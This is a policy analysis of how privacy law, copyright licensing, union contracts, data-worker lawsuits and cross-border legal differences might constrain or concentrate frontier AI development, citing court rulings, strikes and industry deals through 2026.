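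Demirer and colleagues also found that data and computing are strong complements, so a firm cannot easily replace one with the other. If this were true of frontier AI, a developer that lost data would get less out of extra chips, and privacy law would slow development more than its direct cost suggests. But most of the firms in their sample were service or software companies, and the cloud records do not show what data the firms stored or how they used it. A frontier developer can probably replace data with computing more easily, because it can generate synthetic text or train on the same text again.

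The behaviour of websites in 2018 seems more relevant. Under the EDPB's opinion, a company that uses somebody else's model has to check how the developer trained it. This gives a worried hospital or bank a reason to choose a well-known developer with a large legal department over a start-up, much as websites kept Google. The extra revenue would help the large developer buy compute. Privacy law could therefore speed up the leading companies slightly, even while raising their compliance costs.

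### The claim that licensing protects the richest developers

Critics of copyright make a similar argument about licences. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that considers AI training fair use, warns that broad licensing requirements "risk entrenching Big Tech's dominance" and shutting out small developers. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025), which republished an EFF post, adds that licensing could make academic research based on machine learning "prohibitively complicated and expensive". EFF also doubts that working artists would receive much of the money, because publishers and studios have far more bargaining power and could take the new rights for themselves.

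Prices in existing deals make the worry about small developers plausible. At the rate HarperCollins negotiated, a licence for all the books in the Bartz settlement would cost about $800 million a year. A start-up that had raised $100 million could pay for about six weeks of that licence.

People often combine this point with a different one from Sag (2025), who argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that only large rights holders with concentrated collections can sign licences, and that such deals cannot supply the amount of text a leading model needs. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag says that licensing can cope with millions of rights, as it does in music, but "simply won't scale into the billions". He was commenting on a statement in which the US Justice Department supported OpenAI and warned that a broad licensing requirement would threaten competition,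 innovation and national security.

If Sag is right, though, money would not solve the problem for large developers either. A rule that nobody could comply with would hold back OpenAI as well as start-ups, so it would slow frontier AI much more than a rule that only the rich could afford to follow. Licensing protects the richest developers only if it is expensive but possible. In practice, a court ruling might have both effects to some degree, with large companies licensing the main archives and all developers losing access to part of the rest of the web.

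The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Jacob Noti-Victor suggest that large developers could entrench themselves without any new rule. Under their theory of "anticompetitive acquiescence", companies such as OpenAI and Amazon pay for licences that fair use might make unnecessary. If courts then treat those deals as evidence of a working licensing market, smaller companies may have to pay too. Jing (2026) replies in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism* that such a precedent would have little practical effect because content owners gain little by suing small start-ups with no cash.

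### Why free use may favour them too

Copyhype, a blog that defends copyright, points out that collecting, cleaning and processing unlicensed text is also expensive, so the largest companies already have the advantage. Its example is Anthropic, which hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to build a collection of professionally edited books that competitors would not have. The example fits because Judge Alsup's ruling in Bartz allowed that kind of scanning. Fair use spared Anthropic from negotiating with authors, but buying and scanning millions of printed books is a large fixed cost.

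The technology newsletter Disconnect complains that activists who once fought the film and music industries now defend some of the world's biggest companies. It describes a campaign by Chamber of Progress, a lobby group that represents Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, to keep training legal without licences. This opposition seems odd if licensing favours large developers, but a company can oppose a cost that would hurt its competitors more. Chamber of Progress may think that free data is worth more to its members than keeping out start-ups. An article in Lawfare is sceptical of using copyright against big technology companies, partly because the largest copyright owners are very big companies themselves.

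Better-designed licences could reduce the disadvantage for small developers. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) attributes the risk of market concentration to private deals and calls for standard terms of access. Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* proposes making companies disclose the terms and prices of their deals, and including small and regional publishers. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that journalists, researchers and artists need to negotiate together because individually they have too little power to get reasonable terms.

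A compulsory licence would go further by letting anyone use the works at a price set by law. The United States already has one for songs. Once a song has been released, other musicians can record their own version if they pay the official royalty.

The effect on small developers would depend heavily on how the law set the price. A flat fee of $800 million would be 80 times the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million a year. A royalty of 1% of revenue would cost that start-up $100,000, and would cost OpenAI $240 million at its March 2026 rate of revenue. The royalty would be fairer to small developers and no barrier to entry, but it would do little to slow frontier AI development. Developers would pay nothing until they had something to sell, and copyright owners could no longer refuse permission or ask a court to stop the training.

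### What has happened to small companies and open projects

Ross Intelligence, which shut down in 2021 because of the cost of defending Thomson Reuters's lawsuit, is the clearest case of litigation closing a small company. EFF regards copyright as a tool that powerful companies use to control competitors, and Ross fits this description well, since it was a start-up that wanted Thomson Reuters's customers. The case also exposes a gap in Jing's argument, because an owner who can expect little in damages from a company with no money still has a reason to sue if it wants to get rid of a competitor.

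Other small defendants have survived by changing their products. Universal Music sued the music generator Udio in 2024 and settled in October 2025. Udio agreed to build a licensed service and stopped letting users download the songs they made. The settlement left Udio with much less control over what it could offer.

Anthropic, by its own account the smallest of the language model companies facing such suits, paid $1.5 billion and kept growing. A company with a hundredth of its revenue could not have paid nearly that much, and the plaintiffs would probably have had to accept much less or force it into bankruptcy. Jing may be right that copyright owners will ignore start-ups at first. But the risk of a suit rises as a start-up succeeds, because it then has money to pay and more investors whom a suit could frighten. Copyright may therefore hinder companies' growth more than their entry into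 the market.

Most known licences are between large companies. According to Sag, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have signed deals with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, News Corp, Condé Nast, Hearst and Reddit. EFF put the market for training data licences at $2.5 billion. The pattern of deals is consistent with the claim that only rich developers can afford licences, but it would also arise if small developers relied on fair use and nobody sued them. Small deals also get less press coverage.

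Many start-ups build on a model that another company has already trained. They don't need a licence for the original training data, since they never copied it. This makes it easier to start an AI business, but it gives the few companies that train large models even more influence.

University and open-model projects such as Apertus, Comma and the Norwegian models have continued, though with less data or more work. The fear that licensing would make academic work impossible seems better founded in the United States, where researchers depend on fair use, than in the EU, where opt-outs do not bind scientific researchers.

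Disclosing training data carries a legal risk. Meta's first Llama paper named Books3 as a source, and authors who sued the company used this as evidence. Meta disclosed much less about the data for later models. A project that publishes its whole dataset cannot reduce this risk by disclosing less. Newcomers also lose access to material that earlier developers have already used. A Danish anti-piracy group got Books3 taken offline in 2023, but this did not affect the models already trained on it.

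### What concentration would mean for catastrophic risk

People who want developers to slow down together might welcome a smaller industry, because an agreement is easier to reach and monitor among a few companies than among many. If each developer independently had a 90% chance of keeping to an agreed pause, the chance that all of them would do so would be 73% with three developers and 35% with ten. In reality the chances are linked, because a company is more likely to break the agreement if it suspects that another already has. This makes a large group even harder to hold together.

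Less competition might also make caution easier, because a developer with few close rivals can delay a model for another month of testing without losing many customers. But protection from newcomers would make first place more valuable, so the remaining companies might race each other harder. Any agreement among a few dominant companies would also look more like a cartel, and subscribers have already sued four developers over their public statements about slowing down.

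If the costs drove out smaller companies, however, a few executives could control systems on which everyone else depends. If one of them wanted to use AI to gain political power, fewer companies would have comparable systems to resist with. A flaw in one widely used model could also affect a large part of the economy at once. Governments would have fewer independent experts to consult, and the surviving companies would have more money for lobbying. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* focuses mainly on the concentration of capital and the decline of journalism and other shared sources of information, but weaker journalism would also make it harder for the public to notice what AI companies were doing.

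Privacy and copyright costs are unlikely to change the number of frontier developers much. The leading companies can pay them, and the price of compute already keeps nearly everyone else out. The costs are more likely to drive out companies and research groups well below the frontier, including some of the people best able to scrutinize frontier development. Independent safety researchers often study open models because they need access to the weights, and sometimes to the training data. A rule that made publishing such models too risky would leave fewer outsiders able to examine what the leading companies build.

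## Strikes, union contracts and claims by data workers

A company can pay a fine or a licence fee and keep training, but money helps less when the people it depends on refuse to work. Strikers also don't have to wait for a judge. However, the best-known strikes over AI have been against film studios and game companies, most of which use AI systems that other companies build. The people who rate answers and write problems for frontier models are much more directly involved in training, but few of them belong to a union.

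### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Its members could return to work on 27 September, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). According to McGuireWoods, another law firm, the union demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use its output as source material, and that nobody train AI on scripts covered by the union's contract. Only the demand about training would have affected how companies build models, and the writers did not win it.

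Article 72 of the contract the writers did win, published in WGA (2023), mostly protects pay and credit. A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite must disclose that AI produced it and pay at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus the extra sum due to a writer who starts without assigned material. A studio also can't make a writer use ChatGPT to write a script. Both sides only reserved their rights on AI training. A writer who has kept certain rights in a script can still argue that training on it infringes them, but could have made that copyright claim without a strike. Members approved the contract by 99%, as the European Audiovisual Observatory (2023) reports.

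The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in the same year, but its contract did no more to restrict training. DLA Piper (2023) found that the contract did not prohibit using members' performances to train AI tools and contained only a promise to meet "regularly" to discuss possible payment. SAG-AFTRA told members it could return to the subject if the courts and the Copyright Office found that training requires consent. The union was therefore relying on the copyright dispute to give it more bargaining power.

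Meta released Llama 2 four days after the actors joined the writers on strike. Neither union's members helped build it, so there was no reason for the strikes to delay it.

### Games and commercials

SAG-AFTRA's video game performers were on strike from July 2024 to June 2025. One of the main disagreements was about old recordings. According to SAG-AFTRA's comparison of the two sides' positions (2025), the union wanted protection for every digital replica and every use of generative AI, regardless of when the performance was recorded. The companies offered to cover only work recorded more than about three months after ratification. Earlier recordings would have had no such protection, even though a company could use them to build a copy of a performer's voice.

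SAG-AFTRA members approved the 2025 Interactive Media Agreement with 95% in favour, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025). The law firm's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that a company needs a performer's separate, signed consent to use a replica, and that the consent form must describe the use reasonably specifically. If the replica speaks new dialogue, the company pays the performer per line of about ten words. Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must also report which characters used replicas. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* notes that performers can suspend their consent during a strike, so a company can't keep working with their digital voices. The law firm mentions no limit on training in its account of the terms.

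The union's 2025 contract for commercials came closer. SAG-AFTRA told members that it contained "the first restrictions on using performers' work to train A.I. models". A footnote in the contract, SAG-AFTRA (2025), extends its AI terms to performances used as training data, even those recorded years earlier. The union had wanted the same for games. But the contract binds the companies that make commercials, and a developer that had copied the commercials from the web would not be a party to it. Even a total ban on training with those companies' footage would remove a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's data.

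### The 2026 contracts

The studios renewed both Hollywood contracts in 2026 without another strike. The actors' talks ran from 9 February to 2 May, with a six-week break, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), a statement from the studios' bargaining body. Screen Daily (2026) reports that SAG-AFTRA's members ratified the deal with 91.4% in favour.

Both contracts include specific terms on AI training for the first time. The writers' contract (WGA, 2026) requires a studio to notify the union if it licenses scripts for AI training, and to discuss the licence if the union asks. The actors' contract has a nearly identical clause covering performances (Association of Talent Agents, *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement*, 2026). Neither union can veto a licence, and neither clause sets a payment.

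The clauses are also narrow. They apply only if the studio receives compensation, the company buying the licence is not an affiliate, and the resulting system is commercially available to the public. Amazon owns a film studio and builds its own models, so it could probably give the studio's scripts to its model developers without telling the union. The clauses also wouldn't cover a custom model for a studio's own use, like the one the AI company Runway agreed in 2024 to train on Lionsgate's films for the studio's filmmakers. Nor do they require notice when a developer trains on scripts without a licence.

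The actors won more on the use of AI in productions. A "synthetic" is an AI-generated character that looks like a real person but is not a copy of anyone recognisable. Producers have agreed that they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the contract does not define this phrase, so an arbitrator may have to. From July 2027, producers will also need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language.

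| Contract | Training | AI in productions | Digital copies of performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | Rights reserved, no limit | AI drafts can't reduce pay or credit | Not relevant |
| Actors, 2023 | No limit, a promise of talks | Notice and bargaining over synthetics | Consent for most uses |
| Commercials, 2025 | Some restrictions, according to the union | Some rules on generative AI | Consent, normally sought 48 hours ahead |
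| Video games, 2025 | No limit reported | Ordinary tools such as noise reduction exempt | Consent, pay by the line, usage reports |
| Writers, 2026 | Notice and discussion of paid licences | 2023 terms continue | Not relevant |
| Actors, 2026 | Notice and discussion of paid licences | Synthetics need "significant additional value" | Minimum pay, consent for dubbing |

The writers had priorities other than AI. The union's summary of the deal, WGA (2026), calls the health fund "a key focus" and expects it to gain at least $321 million, while the new AI terms take up one short paragraph. This is a sensible choice for people who need health insurance, but it makes the union an unreliable ally for anyone who wants to slow AI. The writers' contract runs until May 2030 and the actors' until June 2030. Hollywood contracts normally forbid strikes during their term, so neither union is likely to strike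 against the studios over AI before then.

The notice clauses could still raise the price of training data. A union that knows what a studio charged for a licence can demand a share for its members, and the studio may pass that cost on to the developer. How much a developer would pay also depends on how courts rule in the fair use cases.

### Kenyan workers against Meta and its contractors

The most prominent lawsuits by data workers began in Nairobi, where the outsourcing company Sama employed people to remove violent and sexual posts from Facebook. Sama dismissed one moderator, Daniel Motaung, after he tried to organise his colleagues, and he sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged exploitation and union-busting, and said the work had left him with severe trauma. When Sama stopped moderating content in early 2023, about 185 moderators brought a second case. They said that Sama had dismissed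 them unlawfully and that Majorel, the contractor that took over, had refused to hire them because they had worked for Sama.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it did not employ the moderators or operate in Kenya. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could proceed. The ruling matters beyond Kenya because companies that outsource their data work usually rely on the contractor to take on any legal claims. But three years after Motaung sued, no court had decided whether Meta owed him anything.

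The Kenyan government was also worried about losing the industry, and any country that competes for this work has a reason to weaken claims that might drive it away. In December 2024 President William Ruto told a public meeting that Kenya had changed its law so that outsourcing companies would not face such suits again, although the bill he was apparently referring to had not yet passed.

Moderating Facebook is a different job from training a language model, so even a complete victory for the moderators would not have delayed Llama. Sama's work for OpenAI is more relevant. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that Sama's workers had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for take-home pay of between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter to detect such text. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT that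 November. Losing the labels could have harmed only the filter, which made ChatGPT safer to use but no more capable.

In May 2023, more than 150 moderators and data workers voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Kenyan data labellers later formed their own association. Neither group has a contract with a frontier developer, and a strike in one city would be hard to sustain because the same work can be done in another country.

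### American suits over pay and employment status

In the United States, data workers have mostly argued that labelling companies wrongly treat them as independent contractors. Former workers sued Scale AI on these grounds in December 2024 and January 2025, when it was one of the largest suppliers of training data. Another suit, in May 2025, accused its competitor Surge AI of failing to pay workers for training and other time. The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale but dropped the case in May 2025.

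California's test for contractor status favours workers. To treat someone as a contractor, a company has to show that it does not control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business (as plumbing is for a bank), and that the person has an independent business of the same kind. The second condition is hard for a data-labelling company to meet when it hires labellers, because labelling is what it sells.

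If the workers won, they would gain a minimum wage, overtime and sick pay, and their employer would have to pay payroll taxes. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, said in October 2025 that it paid its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. If employee status added 30% to that, the extra cost would be about $165 million a year, shared among all of Mercor's customers. That total is about 0.4% of what Anthropic alone spends on compute and infrastructure at its recent rate. Mercor has probably grown since, and it is only one supplier, but even ten times this cost would be a small item in a frontier developer's budget.

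Back pay could be more serious for the labelling companies themselves. A supplier that owed thousands of workers for several years of unpaid hours might go bankrupt. Its customers would then have to find another supplier, which they can do quickly.

### How fast the work moves

In January 2024 Google told Appen, an Australian company that supplied people to rate Google's search and AI products, that it was ending their contract. Google had provided roughly 30% of Appen's revenue. The work stopped about two months later. Appen's raters had campaigned for higher pay and won a rise a year before Google's decision. Google attributed the decision to a review of its suppliers, so the campaign may not have influenced it.

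Scale abruptly closed its labelling platform Remotasks to Kenyan workers in March 2024. After Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, Google and OpenAI began to withdraw their work within days because they did not want a competitor's partner to see their plans. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year, according to Reuters. Although no labour dispute caused these withdrawals, they are the best available test of how easily frontier developers can replace a large supplier, and neither company reported a delay to a model.

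Meta's moderation work similarly moved from Sama to Majorel, and by 2025 moderators in Accra, Ghana, were doing such work for Meta and preparing to sue over their conditions. The lawsuits in Nairobi raised the cost of operating there, but there was still an incentive to look for a cheaper site.

Ordinary raters have little bargaining power under these conditions. In November 2025 Mercor reportedly ended a project for Meta with about 5,000 workers, then offered many of them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21. A developer has little reason to fear a strike by people who accept a pay cut of almost a quarter because someone else would take the job.

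### Experts who are hard to replace

The argument that labour could constrain AI development is much stronger for specialists. Developers used to pay for simple judgements, such as which of two answers was more polite. They now hire doctors, lawyers, physicists and programmers to write problems that the best models get wrong, along with reliable ways to check the answers. Mercor said in October 2025 that its average pay was above $85 an hour, at least 40 times what Sama's workers took home. The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces and tasks in which a model can practise.

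As models improve, fewer people can write problems that the models fail to solve. In a narrow branch of mathematics, there might be a few dozen such people worldwide, many of whom know each other. If they agreed to refuse this work, a developer could not simply hire replacements in another country. They would also risk little, since most have other jobs. Mercor's figures imply about 17,600 paid hours a day across a pool of more than 30,000 experts, or about 35 minutes each.

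But the small number of hours also makes the work easier to replace. The total across all of Mercor's customers equals about 2,200 people working eight-hour days. A developer that lost one group of specialists could offer them more pay, hire their former students or concentrate on another subject for a few months. A boycott by number theorists would not stop a developer from training models in programming, which matters more for AI research than number theory does.

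### Replacing human ratings with automated ones

A developer also keeps the benefit of ratings it has already bought. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict people's preferences, and it can go on scoring answers while the raters are on strike. Its predictions become less reliable as the main model starts to produce answers unlike any the raters saw, so a very long strike would do more damage than a short one. The game performers' contract lets them suspend consent to their replicas during a strike, but data workers have no similar right over a model trained on their judgements.

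The developer could instead ask an existing language model to compare the answers. In 2023 a Google team led by Harrison Lee trained one summarisation model on human preferences and another on a language model's preferences. People preferred the first model's summaries to those of a baseline trained on neither 73% of the time, and the second's 71% of the time. They showed no clear preference when they compared the two models' summaries directly. But summaries are easy to judge, and an AI rater won't detect a mistake in a proof it can't follow.

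In early 2025 DeepSeek used computer-checked answers in mathematics and code to train R1-Zero, starting from a pretrained model and adding no human demonstrations of reasoning. R1-Zero's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek used several thousand worked examples to start training the version meant for the public. People had also written the problems, but a developer can reuse a good problem many times and across several models.

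Expert judgement is also becoming easier to reuse. For HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations. A language model then applied the criteria, so the doctors did not have to read every new answer. Developers can use the same kind of scoring in training. If the doctors went on strike, developers would get no new criteria from them but could keep using the existing ones.

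*Wired* reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, had laid off more than 200 people who rated and improved AI answers, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using their ratings to train a system to rate answers automatically. When an employer is already automating the work, a demand for higher pay gives it another reason to finish replacing the workers.

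A shortage of raters, like a shortage of novels and newspapers, would probably have little effect on a model's programming ability. Judging whether an answer is honest, considerate or dangerous still depends more on people than programming does. A strike long enough to harm a developer might therefore leave it with a model nearly as capable as before but less carefully aligned.

### The developers' own researchers

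Research staff have far more power than data workers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors left. No court has forced a frontier developer to change course that quickly. But the staff wanted to reinstate a leader who favoured faster development, and they planned to continue the same work at Microsoft if he did not return.

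Tadepalli's model of research at Anthropic gives a rough idea of what a strike could do. In the model, losing half the researchers while keeping all the chips would slow software progress by about 32%, and losing a tenth would slow it by about 6%. The true effect could be larger if the people who left were the only ones who understood a training run, or smaller if AI systems took over much of their work. AI already does enough of the research at leading companies that researchers' leverage may not last.

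In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Other companies took on the work, so the protest affected Google more than the military. In 2025 about 300 staff at Google DeepMind in London were reportedly seeking to join a union, largely over military uses of its technology.

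A strike over catastrophic risk would face several obstacles. US labour law protects employees who stop work over pay and conditions, but the protection is much less clear for those who stop work over what their company builds. Researchers also own shares that a long pause could make less valuable. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion worth of shares. A researcher who resigns alone may speed up a competitor by joining it, since California refuses to enforce most non-compete agreements.

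Britain allows noncompete agreements if they are reasonable, and *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had paid some departing staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year. This practice keeps skilled researchers idle more directly than any union contract described here, although the company uses it to protect its lead.

The effect of a walkout depends as much on who leaves as on how many leave. The researchers most willing to leave over safety are likely to do a disproportionate share of the safety work. In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned within hours of each other. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and four months after the resignations it released its next major model, o1.

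## Whether development moves to countries and companies with fewer constraints

Data work moves easily between countries, and developers could respond to copyright and privacy claims by training their models where the law is more lenient. Development can also shift without anyone moving, if a company not subject to the claims catches up with the companies they slow down. In both cases someone still builds the dangerous system, perhaps with less care.

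### Six countries' and regions' rules on training

Copyright is territorial, so the law of the place where a copy is made normally applies to it. A developer that does all its copying outside the EU is therefore subject to another country's copyright law, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2024) explains. The developer's staff wouldn't have to move, because researchers in California can start a training run in a Singapore data centre.

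Japan has had one of the most lenient copyright rules since 2019. Anyone, including a company, may copy works to analyse them, as long as the purpose isn't to enjoy the ideas or feelings they express. Copyright owners have no general right to opt out. The rule does not cover copying that would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, such as copying a database that the owner sells for data analysis.

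Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act also permits commercial data analysis, and a website's terms of service can't override that permission. The developer must have lawful access to the works, so it can't bypass a paywall.

Britain is much stricter, since its copyright exception covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception with opt-outs, similar to the EU's, and musicians and authors protested. The government rejected that model in March 2026 and turned to market licensing, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions. Australia has no exception for AI training, and its attorney-general ruled one out in October 2025.

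Chinese law is stricter on paper than many people assume. China's copyright statute has no exception for text and data mining, and its 2023 rules on generative AI services require developers to use lawful sources and respect intellectual property. But in a case about pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, courts in Hangzhou suggested that training could be lawful if its purpose was not to reproduce a work's original expression. Chinese courts have decided few such cases, so the law remains unsettled.

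| Place | May a company train without permission? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Usually | No unreasonable harm to the owner |
| Singapore | Yes | Lawful access |
| EU | Yes, unless the owner has opted out | Opt-outs and lawful access |
| UK | No, apart from non-commercial research | Licence needed for commercial copying |
| China | Unsettled | Lawful sources, under the 2023 rules |
| Australia | No specific exception | Licence usually needed |

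### Rulings in Munich and London

In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The case concerned nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced in answer to simple requests. The judges concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, so the weights contained copies. They held that the EU's text-and-data-mining exception covers copies made for analysis, but not copies that remain in the finished model. OpenAI could still appeal.

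*We need to talk about the EU TDM exception and AI training* (Guadamuz, 2025) contrasts GEMA's case with an earlier German one, in which a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that assembled a huge dataset of captioned images, for copying one of his pictures. LAION won. It was preparing a dataset, whereas GEMA could show that a finished product reproduced its members' lyrics.

The Munich ruling makes moving abroad less useful. If the weights contain copies, a company that trained its model in Singapore could still infringe German copyright by installing the model on a server in Frankfurt. But OpenAI might only have to block the lyrics or train future models to memorise less, and neither would require it to give up much training text.

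A London court reached nearly the opposite conclusion a week earlier. Getty Images had sued the British company Stability AI for training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its main copyright claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It then argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in November 2025 because the model's weights did not store the photographs. Getty won only a small part of its case, about trade marks that appeared in some generated images. The judge later allowed it to appeal her decision on the imported copy.

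Training abroad therefore protected Stability from the strongest claim against it, but that isn't evidence that Stability went abroad to escape British law. It was renting large numbers of chips from Amazon, and developers have commercial reasons to rent chips wherever they are available.

The two courts disagreed partly because they had different evidence about memorisation. A developer that can show its model doesn't reproduce works has a reasonable chance, in either country, of defending a model trained abroad. If the model reproduces song lyrics, the developer may have trouble in Germany wherever the training took place.

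### The first generative AI case at the EU's top court

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, and a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the law. In the main example, one of the websites had reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini, when asked to summarise the article, described a 25-metre pool and local critics, neither of which the article mentioned.

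On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the court's adviser on the case, recommended that the judges not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. He added that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits training on protected works. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, press release, 2026).

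Szpunar attached two conditions to training, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as shadow libraries or break through technical protections, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs. A robots.txt file qualifies as an opt-out, and Szpunar thought a website's terms of service might too, if current crawlers can reliably understand them. If terms of service count, developers could lose considerably more text than studies suggest, because the studies that found opt-outs covering less than a tenth of the text counted mainly robots.txt files.

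Most of the opinion is about Gemini fetching news articles to answer questions. Szpunar thinks this can infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot gets round a paywall, or if it copies the article's wording so closely that users no longer need the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary probably passes this test. A publisher that won on this ground could force Google to change Gemini's answers, but Google could keep training the model.

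*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also considers whether EU law can protect works against training carried out outside the EU. If the judges follow his advice and leave out the training questions, they won't have to settle that point in this case. Szpunar warns that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of AI's implications.

A case about Anne Frank's manuscripts could make it easier to enforce copyright against AI models trained abroad. Another adviser to the court appeared to think that a country's copyright law can apply to any online material people there can reach, even if the publisher didn't aim it at them. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* suggests that this approach might help copyright owners pursue AI companies. It would help most against a model that gives European users copied text, because they can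 see the text but not the copying done in training.

### How Recital 106 reaches beyond Europe

The EU's AI Act tries to address training abroad by setting conditions for access to the EU market. Article 53 requires any company that puts a general-purpose model on that market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says this applies wherever the model was trained. The recital's stated aim is to stop developers from gaining an advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

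Suppose a French newspaper opts out of having its articles used for AI training, and an American company then trains a model on them in Singapore. The company may have complied with Singapore's copyright law, but under Recital 106 of the EU AI Act, it should still have left the articles out if it wants to sell the model in France.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act can apply EU copyright rules to copying done abroad. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty on its own, and Article 53 requires developers to have a copyright policy without saying that every copy made abroad must be lawful in Europe. In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, Quintais (2025) points out that the AI Act works like a product safety law, while copyright gives private owners rights within a territory. (Meta and Google supported the project, though Quintais states that he worked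 independently.) Conditions on imported products are common, but it is harder to say whether the EU can make compliance with its copyright rules one of them when the copying was legal where it happened.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% would be about $720 million at its March 2026 rate of revenue. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

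Proving a breach will be difficult. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, which includes the most heavily used web domains, but they don't have to list individual works. A newspaper may learn that a developer collected pages from its website, but not which pages or whether they were collected before the newspaper opted out. Article 53 doesn't give the newspaper a damages claim of its own, so it depends on the Commission to investigate.

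The Act also leaves gaps that matter for catastrophic risk. Quintais notes that it largely exempts models used only internally or for research before commercial release. A developer could train a model on articles whose rights holders had opted out and use it to speed up its own research, provided it never sold that model in Europe. The copyright duties also don't cover organisations that only compile datasets, though developers that train on those datasets must comply.

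Even so, Recital 106 removes much of the reason to move training abroad. Fan and colleagues found that obeying opt-outs hardly changed a small model's average performance. Giving up the European market would cost a large developer far more than deleting the pages whose owners opted out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which includes a chapter on copyright. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Cornelißen writes that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training. If they respect it everywhere, moving a training run won't get them any more text.

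### The Justice Department's case against paid licensing

The US government wants its courts to take almost the opposite approach. On 1 September 2026 the Department of Justice filed the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the publishers' case against OpenAI, urging Judge Stein to hold that training language models on written works is fair use. The statement is not binding and was apparently the government's first intervention in the copyright suits over AI training, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

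The Department first argued that, for national security, the armed forces and intelligence agencies need advanced AI to analyse information, improve weapons and advise commanders, and that foreign adversaries want the same abilities. It said rules that make it much harder to build AI in the United States would therefore "give a competitive advantage to foreign adversaries" who don't have to follow them.

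Like EFF, the Department warned that licensing costs could give the largest technology companies an "oligopoly". It added that the fees would disproportionately benefit established media companies with large archives. It thought cheap AI tools would instead help independent writers compete with those media companies.

The Department made the displacement argument in a footnote, writing that paid licensing would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect US copyright. It took no position on whether licensing was feasible or would threaten the industry's survival.

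The legal argument depends on treating training and output as separate uses. The public sees nothing during training, so the Department argued that training can't replace a newspaper article. If ChatGPT later repeats an article, a court can judge that output separately, and a few such outputs would not justify an order against training in general. An AI-written article that merely competes with a human one does no harm that counts under copyright law.

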